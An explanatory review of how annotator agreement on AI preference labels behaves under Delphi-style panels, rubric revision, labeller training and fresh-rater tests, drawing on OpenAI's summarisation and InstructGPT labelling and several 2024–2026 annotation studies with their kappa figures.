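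A panel can also vote once instead of holding several rounds. For *MedDialogRubrics*, Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) needed over 60,000 criteria for judging how well AI doctors question their patients. Their rubrics are checklists for scoring, not instructions to raters. Language models drafted the criteria, and three experts independently voted to keep or delete each one and could suggest changes. They kept each criterion that at least two experts voted for. The system then merged duplicates and incorporated the suggestions.

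This is a practical way to handle so many criteria, and voting independently prevents experts from conforming to each other's votes. But a two-to-one vote has the same result as a unanimous one. The procedure also gives experts who voted to delete a criterion no chance to check whether the edited version meets their objection.

### Agreement after seeing the answers

Annotator training for a chess dataset shows how misleading agreement can be when people have already seen the answers. For *DELICHESS*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) recorded small groups discussing chess puzzles online and hired people to label what each message did in the conversation, whether the speaker sounded certain, and whether an AI moderator could usefully make the same kind of contribution.

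Fourteen candidates labelled 34 training messages, and the team hired the 12 whose labels best matched a reference set. These 12 had a mean kappa of 0.494 with the reference, which rose to 0.884 after they saw the reference labels and revised their own. Zhu and colleagues warn that the second figure shows only how candidates responded to the reference and must not be read as independent agreement. A candidate could score highly by copying the reference labels without understanding them.

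Later, the team had 12 complete dialogues labelled a second time, independently. The table compares the kappas.

| Type of label | Before seeing the reference | After seeing it | Independent second labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function of the message | 0.554 | 0.916 | 0.715 |
| Certainty of the speaker | 0.570 | 0.894 | 0.923 |
| Usefulness for an AI moderator | 0.357 | 0.842 | 0.610 |

The columns aren't fully comparable, because the last compares two sets of annotators' labels and the others compare candidates with the reference. Still, annotators agreed much less on function and usefulness in other dialogues than the revised training labels had suggested. Agreement on certainty did not drop in this way. Annotators label certainty by a concrete rule, looking for markers of doubt such as "maybe" and "I think".

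A Delphi panel that relabels pairs it has already discussed gets a figure like those in the middle column. Panellists may remember how the group settled a pair, or may have written a rubric clause to fit it, so their agreement on that pair is weak evidence of how well they will agree on a new one. New pairs solve this problem only if the panel labels them before getting any feedback. Once panellists see how the labels split, some will move towards the majority, as people in Dalkey's groups moved towards the median.

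### A procedure for preference labels

Adapted to preference labels, the method could run as follows.

1. **Choose the pairs.** The organiser draws them at random from the kinds of prompts that the reward model will have to score, and sets some aside for a final test. Easy pairs would flatter any rubric. The makers of *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a collection of legal preference pairs, kept only those with a sufficiently clear gap in automatic scores and a human annotator who confirmed the result. That may suit a benchmark, but it removes many of the disputes that a panel needs to see.
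2. **Label independently, with reasons.** Each panellist picks a response and names the clause that decided the choice, so that the organiser can trace a disagreement to particular words.
3. **Return the splits and reasons anonymously.** Panellists see how many people chose each response and why, but not who they were.
4. **Revise only the contested clauses.** The panel leaves the rest of the rubric alone, so that any change in agreement has fewer possible causes.
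5. **Relabel.** The panel labels the disputed pairs again to check that the new wording covers them. It then labels a new batch, with each member working alone and before any feedback.
6. **Stop by a preset rule.** For example, the panel stops when alpha on a new batch reaches a chosen value, or after four rounds if it never does.
7. **Freeze the rubric.** Nobody changes the wording after this point.
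8. **Test it on new pairs.** The panel labels the reserved pairs once, without discussion. Fresh raters, who know the rubric only as a document, label them too.

The feedback in step 3 puts more pressure on panellists to conform than the feedback in Dalkey's experiments did. Panellists who estimate a number can see a median and quartiles, which leave room for a range of answers. When they choose between two responses, the vote count shows them which one the majority chose. An organiser worried about conformity could share the panellists' reasons and withhold the count.

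The chess discussions give some support for relying on reasons. Participants who disagreed with their group's most talkative member were more likely to adopt that member's answer if the member gave reasons more often or started with the best answer. The member's share of the talk had no clear effect. These are correlations from open discussion, so they don't prove that reasons changed anyone's mind.

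For step 4, Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran a similar procedure with AI judges instead of people. Five models from three companies applied rubrics to news summaries, medical conversations and everyday dialogue, and the researchers counted how often the judges gave different verdicts on each clause. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then read the judges' reasons and rewrote the 23 clauses they disagreed on most. As a control, it also rewrote 23 clauses drawn at random from the rest. The researchers then measured agreement on items that had not been used in the rewriting.

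On the news summaries, alpha rose from 0.577 to about 0.65, while rewriting random clauses barely raised it, so it can matter which clauses a panel revises. On the other two datasets, the gain fell short of the threshold set in advance. Agreement with human experts did not detectably improve on any of the three, even on the summaries, where the judges agreed more with one another. Step 8 should therefore also include a check against verified facts or specialists' judgements.

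The reserved pairs also protect against mistaking luck for a better rubric. Suppose two raters agree on 80 percent of pairs in the long run, a kappa of 0.60, and revising the rubric doesn't change that. In a batch of 100, they have about a 13 percent chance of agreeing on at least 85, which gives a kappa of at least 0.70. If they stop revising at 0.70 and label up to three batches, they have about a one in three chance of reaching it with a rubric that is no better than the first draft.

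An invented example shows how a clause might change. A user has forgotten their home router password and asks how to get back in. Response A gives four steps for a factory reset. Response B gives the same steps, warns that the reset will erase the network's settings and adds three paragraphs on choosing strong passwords. The draft rubric contains the clause "Prefer the more complete response." Three of the five panellists choose B and two choose A.

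Two of the three people who chose B mention the warning in their reasons, and the third likes the advice on passwords. Both people who chose A think B makes the answer hard to find by adding things the user didn't ask about. The panel replaces the clause with this one: "A response is complete if it gives what the user asked for and warns of any loss that could follow. Further advice does not count in its favour." All five now choose B.

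Their unanimity is weak evidence because they wrote the clause with this pair in mind. Suppose the next batch contains two responses that both give the right steps and the right warning, but one adds a long background section. The new clause gives no credit for the background and leaves open whether to count it as a fault. All five panellists might still choose the shorter response because they remember the complaints about buried answers. They would then be agreeing for a reason that isn't in the rubric, and fresh raters who never read those complaints might disagree with each other.

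### The closest direct tests

No published study appears to have tested the whole design, in which a Delphi panel and an anonymous crowd label the same pairs and a developer trains a reward model on each set of labels.

In current projects, researchers may settle the reference answers among themselves and test annotators against them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected preferences between long AI-written research reports. Its 16 annotators first had to match the authors' labels on at least 80 percent of 20 practice pairs, which the authors had settled after long discussion, and pass a debriefing with the lead annotator. A test this short can't precisely measure how well an annotator agrees with the authors. Someone who would match them on only 70 percent of pairs in the long run would still get at least 16 of the 20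 right about one time in four.

*EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers had experts rank five AI-edited versions of a picture and converted the rankings into preference pairs. To test their method, they had four experts rank images alone and another eight work in pairs, with each pair discussing the images until it agreed on a ranking. The researchers then measured how often the lone experts gave identical rankings, and how often the pairs did.

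| What the experts ranked | Lone experts | Pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|
| How well the edit followed the instruction | 90.29% | 93.33% |
| Whether the rest of the image stayed the same | 82.88% | 95.00% |
| Overall quality | 79.06% | 90.32% |

These figures compare pairs with other pairs, so conformity within a pair can't by itself explain the rise. Luo and colleagues think discussion helped people notice small faults that one person easily misses, such as a distorted background. That would fit the large gain on whether the rest of the image stayed the same.

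But each pair also combined two people's judgements. Averaging the rankings of two experts who never spoke would probably also have produced closer agreement between pairs than between individuals. The study had no such comparison group, and the pairs usually spent more time on each sample. The experts also discussed images openly and did not revise a rubric, so they produced no improved instructions for other raters. The researchers trained their reward model on scores from GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rather than on the experts' labels, which they used to test it.

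*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes an experiment on the training half of the design. Three annotators independently judged which of two chatbot responses was more engaging. The team trained some reward models only on the pairs where all three agreed, and others on every pair, using one annotator's label chosen at random. This tests what happens when a developer discards disputed pairs, whereas a panel rewrites the rubric to get usable labels for them.

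## Preference labelling at OpenAI, from an outsourced crowd to closely supervised labellers

In 2019 and again in 2020, OpenAI had people choose the best summary of Reddit posts. A vendor's freelance workers supplied the labels for the first project. For the second, the researchers trained the labellers themselves and stayed in touch with them throughout, and these labellers agreed with the researchers much more often than the freelancers had. The two projects are the closest OpenAI's published work comes to comparing a distant crowd with a small group that shares context.

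### A vendor's crowd in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or a descriptive style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. For each prompt, a labeller picked the best of four responses. Scale AI provided the labellers, and the researchers gave the company written instructions and about 100 example comparisons they had labelled themselves.

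The instructions were a few lines long. Under them, a good summary of a Reddit post was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that was not in the post. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labellers and collected items on which several of them agreed. It then put these items in the freelancers' work as tests and removed people who did badly. A freelancer could pass such a test and still differ from the researchers on close calls, because the test contained only items that the trusted labellers had found clear.

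Two of the authors later labelled a sample of 100 queries that five labellers had each answered. An author and a labeller chose the same response in 44 percent of sentiment comparisons and 38 percent of summary comparisons. With four options, random choices would match 25 percent of the time. Two labellers matched in 38 percent of sentiment comparisons and 46 percent of summary comparisons, and two authors in 62 and 61 percent. (The paper's main text gives 38 and 46 percent as the rates between authors and labellers, but the full table assigns them to pairs of labellers.)

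On summaries, labellers thus matched one another somewhat more often than they matched the authors. The eight-point gap could be sampling error, but other results also suggest that the labellers had their own standard. They preferred a text's first three sentences to a human-written summary for 97 percent of Reddit posts and 89 percent of news articles. The model trained on these preferences learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles.

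Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. A copied sentence is usually true, and a labeller can spot copying much faster than check a paraphrase. The researchers concluded that the labellers had judged a different kind of quality from the one they wanted the model to learn. The researchers noticed too late, partly because they collected labels while the model was training. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels had already gone into the reward model.

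Carelessness doesn't explain all the disagreement, since Ziegler and colleagues differed among themselves on nearly four comparisons in ten. Often each of the four summaries had a different fault, and the labeller had to decide which mattered least. The team suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary instead. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

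### A trained team in 2020

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summarizing Reddit posts, this time with larger models and two summaries per comparison. They collected labels in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check the labels.

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few labellers to do the same, discussed disagreements with them and then drafted instructions for a larger group. This process resembles the proposed panel, except that the discussion was open and the researchers made the final decisions.

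New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept labellers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. During the main work, labellers wrote down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. They then recorded on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. They earned an hourly wage rather than a fee per comparison, so they had less reason to rely on quick checks such as looking for copied sentences.

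The written criteria covered six qualities, roughly in order of importance: whether the summary captured the essence of the post, then clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The instructions gave no firm rule for trading one quality against another. The researchers told labellers they would learn this "through practice and feedback". Someone who received only the document would therefore have lacked the part of the standard needed to decide close calls.

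The researchers stayed in contact with labellers after training. Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, and the researchers showed labellers where they had disagreed. Labellers could ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disputed cases with a researcher by video. The team dismissed the weakest performers.

The table compares agreement in the two projects. The figures in brackets correct for chance in the same way as kappa.

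| | 2019, sentiment | 2019, Reddit summaries | 2020, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options per comparison | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Two labellers | 38% (0.17) | 46% (0.28) | 72% (0.44) |
| A labeller and a researcher | 44% (0.25) | 38% (0.17) | 73% (0.46) |
| Two researchers | 62% (0.49) | 61% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |

The 73 percent agreement between labellers and researchers in 2020 is an estimate for the whole training corpus. The researchers measured their agreement with one another on a smaller set of summaries, all from a single model. On that set, labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

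After correction for chance, the researchers agreed with one another no better in 2020 than in 2019, but the labellers' agreement had risen to the researchers' level. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because picking the best of four similar summaries is harder than choosing between two, and the correction doesn't fully allow for that. Stiennon and colleagues also left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, which raises agreement.

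Taking the majority choice of three labellers also raised agreement with a researcher, from 72 to 77 percent. A simple model gives nearly the same result. Suppose that each comparison has a usual choice, which any labeller or researcher makes 83 percent of the time. Two people then agree 72 percent of the time. A majority of three makes the usual choice 92 percent of the time and agrees with a single researcher 78 percent of the time. Even a majority of a thousand would agree with that researcher only 83 percent of the time, because the researcher also departs from the usual choice. The rise is therefore about what one would expect if labellers and researchers shared a standard and were equally inconsistent in applying it.

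The researchers agreed with one another about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two varied samples from one trained model, and about 80 percent of the time on the easiest, between a model's summary and one written by a person. Agreement was about 95 percent on comparisons they had discussed together.

The last figure does not measure independent agreement, because people who have discussed a pair know what the others think of it, much as the chess annotators knew the reference labels when they revised their own. The figures of 65 to 80 percent better indicate how often two of the researchers would agree on an unfamiliar pair.

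### Screening for InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a much wider range of requests, from brainstorming to rewriting emails. They produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows users' instructions. About 40 contractors, hired through Scale AI and the freelancing platform Upwork, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt.

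The team chose these labellers with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers compared these with their own labels. They aimed for at least 75 percent agreement on each task but did not apply the cutoff strictly. On the summary project, two researchers had agreed only 73 percent of the time, so a typical researcher there might have missed a 75 percent cutoff. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

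The chosen labellers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. The team also hired a second group from the same vendors, without a screening test, to see whether people who had produced none of the training data would like the model's responses. Its members agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time. The margins of error are about 1.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

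This result makes it hard to credit screening with the high agreement, but it isn't a clean test because the two groups may have judged different comparisons under different instructions. Ouyang and colleagues kept revising the instructions during the project and reversed a central priority. Labellers were told to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If the unscreened group worked mainly on evaluations, it may have had a more settled rubric to follow.

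### Which change raised agreement

Between 2019 and 2020, the researchers changed how they selected, trained, instructed and paid labellers, how often they talked to them, and how many summaries each comparison contained. They made these changes together, and no comparable group received only some of them, so the studies can't show how much each change contributed, though they contain some clues.

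Selection must have raised the reported agreement to some extent, because the 2020 team kept labellers who agreed with the researchers and then measured that same agreement. Selecting by background looks less promising, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how consistently people judged harm. A developer would have to watch candidates label to find the consistent ones.

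The 2019 project provides the best evidence on written instructions. The authors and the freelancers worked on the same task, with only a few lines of written rules, yet two authors agreed far more often than two freelancers did. The authors must have had advantages that the rules didn't supply. They knew what the project was for and had settled the example comparisons, and they probably took more care. An agreement rate can't show how much each advantage contributed.

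Labellers in 2020 discussed difficult comparisons with one another in the chat room, which may also have raised agreement by making their labels less independent. If some of those comparisons came from the shared pool, the 72 percent agreement between labellers partly reflects those discussions.

Anthropic also worked closely with some of its labellers, including people recruited through an anonymous marketplace. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company's researchers talked every day on Slack, a workplace chat service, with about 30 preferred workers. Roughly half came from Upwork and the rest from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

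### Experts and outsiders

AI companies now pay large numbers of professionals to judge their models. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that start-ups supply lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to grade answers. Outlook Business reports in *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* that OpenAI and Handshake, one of these start-ups, have also asked contractors for real documents, spreadsheets and code from their past or current jobs, along with the original requests.

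Even experts often disagree about which piece of work is better. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. They spent more than an hour on each comparison and wrote detailed justifications, but they agreed 71 percent of the time, about as often as the summary labellers of 2020. The tasks were much harder, so the experts may still have been better judges.

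Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, directly compared trained annotators with people hired from the general public. The trained annotators worked in-house at the Chinese company Baichuan AI, were well educated and had been through several rounds of specialised training. Both groups judged 209 pairs of responses covering general knowledge, reasoning, tables and mathematics, and could choose either response or call a tie.

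The two groups gave the same verdict on 70 percent of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5 percent. Most disagreements were therefore cases where one group saw a difference and the other saw none. When the researchers set ties aside, the groups agreed on 77 percent of pairs and chose opposite responses on 6.5 percent. These rates don't add up to 100, so one group must still have called some pairs ties. The figures imply that when both groups picked a winner, they picked the same one about 92 percent of the time.

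The trained group and the public thus rarely wanted opposite things. But Yan and colleagues don't report how often members of each group agreed with each other. If two trained annotators also agreed only 70 percent of the time, the training would have created no visible gap between them and the public. If they agreed 90 percent of the time, they would have learned a standard that the public didn't share. A panel that reports only its internal agreement leaves out how often its members agree with people outside it.

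How a study counts ties can change its result more than its choice of raters does. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, two people gave the same verdict in 44 percent of comparisons and contradicted each other in 10 percent. In the other 46 percent, one called a tie and the other didn't. A developer could report 44 percent agreement or 90 percent compatibility from the same labels, so a panel should decide how to count ties before it starts.

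### The format of the question

Disagreement also depends on how a project asks for judgements. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, with two annotators per pair. The annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and at a different time chose between the two responses in each pair or declared no preference. The researchers kept the instructions general to leave room for personal interpretation.

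Pairs of annotators agreed 59 percent of the time when they chose the preferred response directly, and 54 percent of the time when the researchers inferred it from separate ratings. Kappa was almost the same, at 0.40 and 0.38, so the results gave little support to the common belief that people's comparisons are more reliable than their ratings.

The same annotators agreed with their own verdicts across the two formats only 60 percent of the time, so changing the format altered a person's verdict about as often as replacing that person with someone else. The pairs that people disputed strongly in one format were also mostly different from those they disputed in the other, and the sizes of the disagreements had a correlation of only 0.2. A panel that rewrites its rubric around disputed pairs may therefore be trying to fix some disputes that would not have occurred if it had asked the question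 differently.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also had language models label the pairs. The models tended to agree with one another more than people did. They often chose the same response as people but often differed from them on how much better it was. Again, high agreement within one group of judges was only weak evidence that another group would agree with them.

### Agreement with oneself

People also contradict themselves when nothing about the question has changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair used personal information about them, and the other did not. Three days later, ten of the participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent.

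| Strength of the first preference | Same response preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Participants changed their verdict on about a third of the pairs, even though they were judging answers to their own questions and didn't have to guess what another user wanted. Not every change was a reversal, because participants could also say that the responses were about the same. With ten people, the figures are imprecise, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance.

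Such unsteadiness limits how well two people can agree. Suppose that someone leans towards one response in every pair but chooses it only 80 percent of the time. On two separate occasions, they will make the same choice with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A second person who leans the same way on every pair, and is equally inconsistent, will also match the first 68 percent of the time. They disagree on about a third of the pairs even though they have the same preferences and no misunderstanding to resolve. If they lean in opposite directions on one pair in ten, their agreement falls only to 64 percent. A developer who saw that figure might blame the rubric or a clash of values, when most of the disagreement came from each person's own inconsistency.

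When two people choose between two responses and their lapses are independent, their expected rate of agreement with each other can't exceed the average of their rates of agreement with themselves when they repeat the comparison. Lapses aren't independent if, for example, both people see the responses in the same order and pick the first one whenever they are unsure. They can then agree more often than this limit. Someone who remembers their earlier choice in a repeat test may copy it, which makes their judgement look steadier than it is.

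Reversing the order of the responses in the second round guards against some of these errors. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. Of the 24 repeat ratings for each quality, 16 matched the original exactly for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The annotators were rating similarity rather than choosing a preferred response, and 24 judgements are too few to separate the three rates. Still, the lower figure for overall similarity fits the view of Ziegler and colleagues that people find it hard to be consistent when they have to weigh several qualities in a single choice.

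Some judgements reflect almost no stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. When the same person scored two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. These inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks.

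A panel can measure this limit with little effort by having each member relabel some pairs several days later, in reverse order and before any discussion. If members agree with themselves 70 percent of the time and with one another 68 percent, their standards are already nearly the same. Rewriting the rubric to settle their differences would then achieve little unless the new wording also made each member more consistent, for example by replacing an overall impression with something they can check. If they agree with themselves 90 percent of the time and with one another 68 percent, they are consistently applying different standards, and discussing the rubric could help much more.

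## Guidelines handed to people who did not write them

When a panel agrees more after rewriting its rubric, the new wording may be clearer, or the panellists may have learned how their colleagues think. A developer can give crowd workers the wording but not that familiarity. To find out how much of the agreement comes from the wording, someone has to give the rubric to raters who were not on the panel.

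Researchers who sort interviews and other texts into categories face the same problem. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* uses "internal reliability" for agreement that only the team behind a codebook can reproduce, and calls agreement statistics inappropriate for a project that aims at nothing more. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) give the usual argument that people who consistently label alike must have absorbed a similar understanding of the guidelines. That inference is safer for strangers than for colleagues who have spent weeks discussing examples, because the colleagues could have got their shared understanding from one another.

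### An experiment with 60 strangers

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested how written guidelines affect labelling when annotators don't discuss them. They recruited 60 people in the United Kingdom through Mechanical Turk and randomly split them into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, in the same order, and only the instructions differed between groups.

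| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, using a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Under the short definition, a post was hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group, such as women, or someone for belonging to one. Two people can accept that definition and still disagree about what counts as abusive. People given the definition agreed with each other no more than people asked for their personal opinion, and the posts that divided the first group did not differ systematically from those that divided the second. Röttger and colleagues concluded that people with little guidance fall back on their own views, even when asked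 to apply a criterion.

Agreement was 21 percentage points higher with the detailed guidelines than with the short definition. However, in the wording printed in the paper, only the people with the detailed guidelines were asked to set aside their personal feelings. The experiment therefore does not completely isolate the effect of the guidelines, though that one instruction is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

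The researchers picked only posts whose three earlier annotators had split two to one, which made the contrast sharper. On an ordinary sample, people would have agreed more without guidelines, so there would have been less disagreement for the guidelines to remove.

Still, this is strong evidence that a document can pass on agreement to people who did not write it. The workers had no training session, chat room or office hours, all of which OpenAI's labellers had for at least part of their work in 2020.

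### Prescriptive and descriptive labelling

Röttger and colleagues ran the experiment to illustrate a distinction close to Coyne's. Descriptive labelling encourages people to answer for themselves, while prescriptive labelling has everyone apply one standard set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying how views of hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

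In a prescriptive project, disagreement shows that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the organiser should find out which and fix it. In a descriptive project, disagreement may reflect a real difference of belief or a careless mistake, and there is no correct label to check against to tell which. Kappa then measures how subjective the task is and is a poor measure of label quality. Descriptive projects also need many more people to represent a population. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 posts.

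Many projects choose neither aim. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets of abusive language and could not clearly assign two of them to either approach. One of the two gave annotators 11 detailed criteria for hate speech, including whether a post "uses a problematic hashtag". Annotators have to decide for themselves which hashtags are problematic, even though the criterion is worded like a rule. The clause "prefer the more helpful response" has the same weakness in a preference rubric, because it leaves annotators to decide what counts as helpful.

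A Delphi panel that writes a rubric prescribes a standard, which people outside the panel can at least read and object to. But Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever chooses the standard can disregard minority views if the people who hold them take no part. A panel of five will leave out most of the groups whose views might matter.

The experiment leaves some of the proposal untested. Its raters sorted single posts into two categories, while preference raters must weigh several qualities of two responses against each other. No panel developed the guidelines over repeated rounds, so the result shows what good guidelines can do but not whether a Delphi process would produce them. The 20 workers' agreement with one another also does not show how often they reached the verdict the guideline writers would have reached.

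### Whether raters who agree are using the document

Raters can also agree without consulting the guidelines much. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had two pairs of annotators judge 200 sentences from news articles, in two batches of 100, using 12 guidelines on what makes a sentence subjective. One pair labelled each sentence subjective or objective in the usual way. The other pair, who never saw those labels, recorded which guidelines applied to each sentence, and the researchers later converted their choices into labels.

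| Krippendorff's alpha | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Pair that chose labels directly | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Pair that chose guidelines, after conversion to labels | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Same pair, on which guidelines applied | 0.29 | 0.39 |

The annotators who chose guidelines often picked different ones but arrived at the same label. Some of this is expected, since 12 guidelines leave more room for disagreement than two labels. But it also means that agreement on labels is weak evidence that people interpret the document the same way. Two raters may both prefer a response, one for its accuracy and the other for its brevity, and then disagree on a pair where the more accurate response is longer.

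The pair who labelled directly said they relied more on their own criteria over time and looked at the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that these annotators may have learned the guidelines well enough not to need them. The labels alone don't show whether this happened. Asking annotators which guideline applies gives a developer that information, but it took about 150 minutes per batch instead of 60.

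### Peer reviews over three rounds

The Röttger experiment compared finished guidelines with almost none. A panel needs to know whether each revision of its rubric also helps people who did not help write it. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, using peer reviews of natural language processing papers. They define lazy thinking as dismissing a paper on superficial grounds, such as by calling its results "not novel" without naming any earlier work.

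Two doctoral students with reviewing experience read short passages from reviews and decided which, if any, of more than a dozen types of lazy thinking each passage showed. A senior researcher settled their disagreements. After the team finished revising the guidelines, a new group of doctoral students, also experienced reviewers, labelled the same passages using the guidelines from each round.

| Round | Guidelines | Passages | Kappa, original pair | Kappa, fresh raters |
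|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing guidelines from the field's main reviewing platform | 50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 2 | Two more categories, fuller descriptions and some broader category names | The same 50 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 3 | Round 2 guidelines with worked examples for each category | 50 new ones | 0.52 | 0.48 |

In the first round, the original pair could usually tell when a passage showed no lazy thinking, but they disagreed about which type the other passages showed and had little confidence in their choices. Their confidence rose with their agreement.

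The fresh raters did almost as well as the original pair in every round. If the pair had improved mainly by getting to know each other's thinking, the fresh raters should have stayed near 0.32. This is the best available evidence that a small group's revisions can help people outside it.

The rise in agreement is less certain. The original pair's rise from 0.31 to 0.38 means they agreed on about three more of the 50 passages, and the fresh raters' rise from 0.32 to 0.36 means about two more. Either rise could easily be chance. The original pair had also seen these passages before and might have remembered how the senior researcher settled them.

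Annotators can agree much more closely when they score the same material again. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), three annotators scored how subjective a set of texts was. On a subset of 250 texts, no two annotators' scores had a correlation above 0.24. When two of them rescored that subset, their correlation was 0.68. Each annotator's second scores matched the other's second scores better than they matched their own first scores. Repetition isn't the only possible cause, because the annotators may have worked out a common way to use the scale in the meantime.

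The third round avoided this problem by using new passages, but these may have been easier to classify, which would have raised both groups' kappas. No group labelled the new passages without the worked examples, so the human results can't separate the effect of the examples from that of easier passages.

Purkayastha and colleagues asked seven language models to classify the third-round passages with and without a worked example in the prompt. With the example, all seven matched the dataset's labels more often, by between 1 and 13 percentage points. The passages were the same in both conditions, so their difficulty cannot explain the gain. Six of the seven also did better on the first 50 passages with the second-round guidelines than with the original ones, though for four of them the gain was under five points, or about two passages. The models had no access to the pair's discussions, so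 some of the improvement must have come from the text.

The human evidence has two gaps. The fresh raters were young researchers in the same field as the people who refined the guidelines, and they already knew what reviewers usually complain about and which complaints are fair. A crowd worker would have to learn that from the document. The paper also reports how well the fresh raters agreed with one another, but not how well they agreed with the original pair, so both groups could have become more consistent while interpreting some categories differently. The team went back to the original pair for the full dataset of 500 passages.

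*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) makes that kind of comparison, but with language models as the new readers. The researchers gave models the codebooks from earlier studies and compared their labels with those of the original human coders. In one study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had an agreement score of about 0.44 with the coders, who had averaged 0.45 with one another. In another, on whether a sentence contains nostalgic rhetoric, the coders' agreement with one another was 0.56, compared with 0.54 between the coders and GPT-5.5 and 0.57 between the coders and Gemma 3-27B. Weaker models often agreed less with the coders.

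Models given only the codebook therefore matched the original coders about as closely as the coders matched each other. But the models were trained on an enormous amount of text, perhaps including the original studies, so their output reflects far more than the codebook's wording. Matching the coders this closely is also a modest standard, because the coders agreed only moderately.

### A newcomer to the stigma study

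*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result after one labeller was replaced. The team was building a collection of news articles and Reddit posts, labelled for whether each text stigmatised people with a mental health condition. In the second round, two psychology professors and a doctoral student all gave the same label to 62 percent of 120 texts. In the third round, another doctoral student who also worked on stigma replaced one of the professors, and all three agreed on 39 percent of 150 texts.

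The paper measures agreement between pairs of annotators with Gwet's AC1, which has the same formula as kappa except for the chance agreement:

p_e = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of texts that the two raters marked as stigmatising, averaged over both.

Honda and Ohyama (2020) explain the reasoning in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Raters agree by chance only when at least one of them labels at random, and a random choice between two labels produces a match half the time. Gwet estimated how often random labelling happens as 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when the labels are evenly split and close to 0 when nearly all of them are the same. Multiplying this estimate by one half gives p_e.

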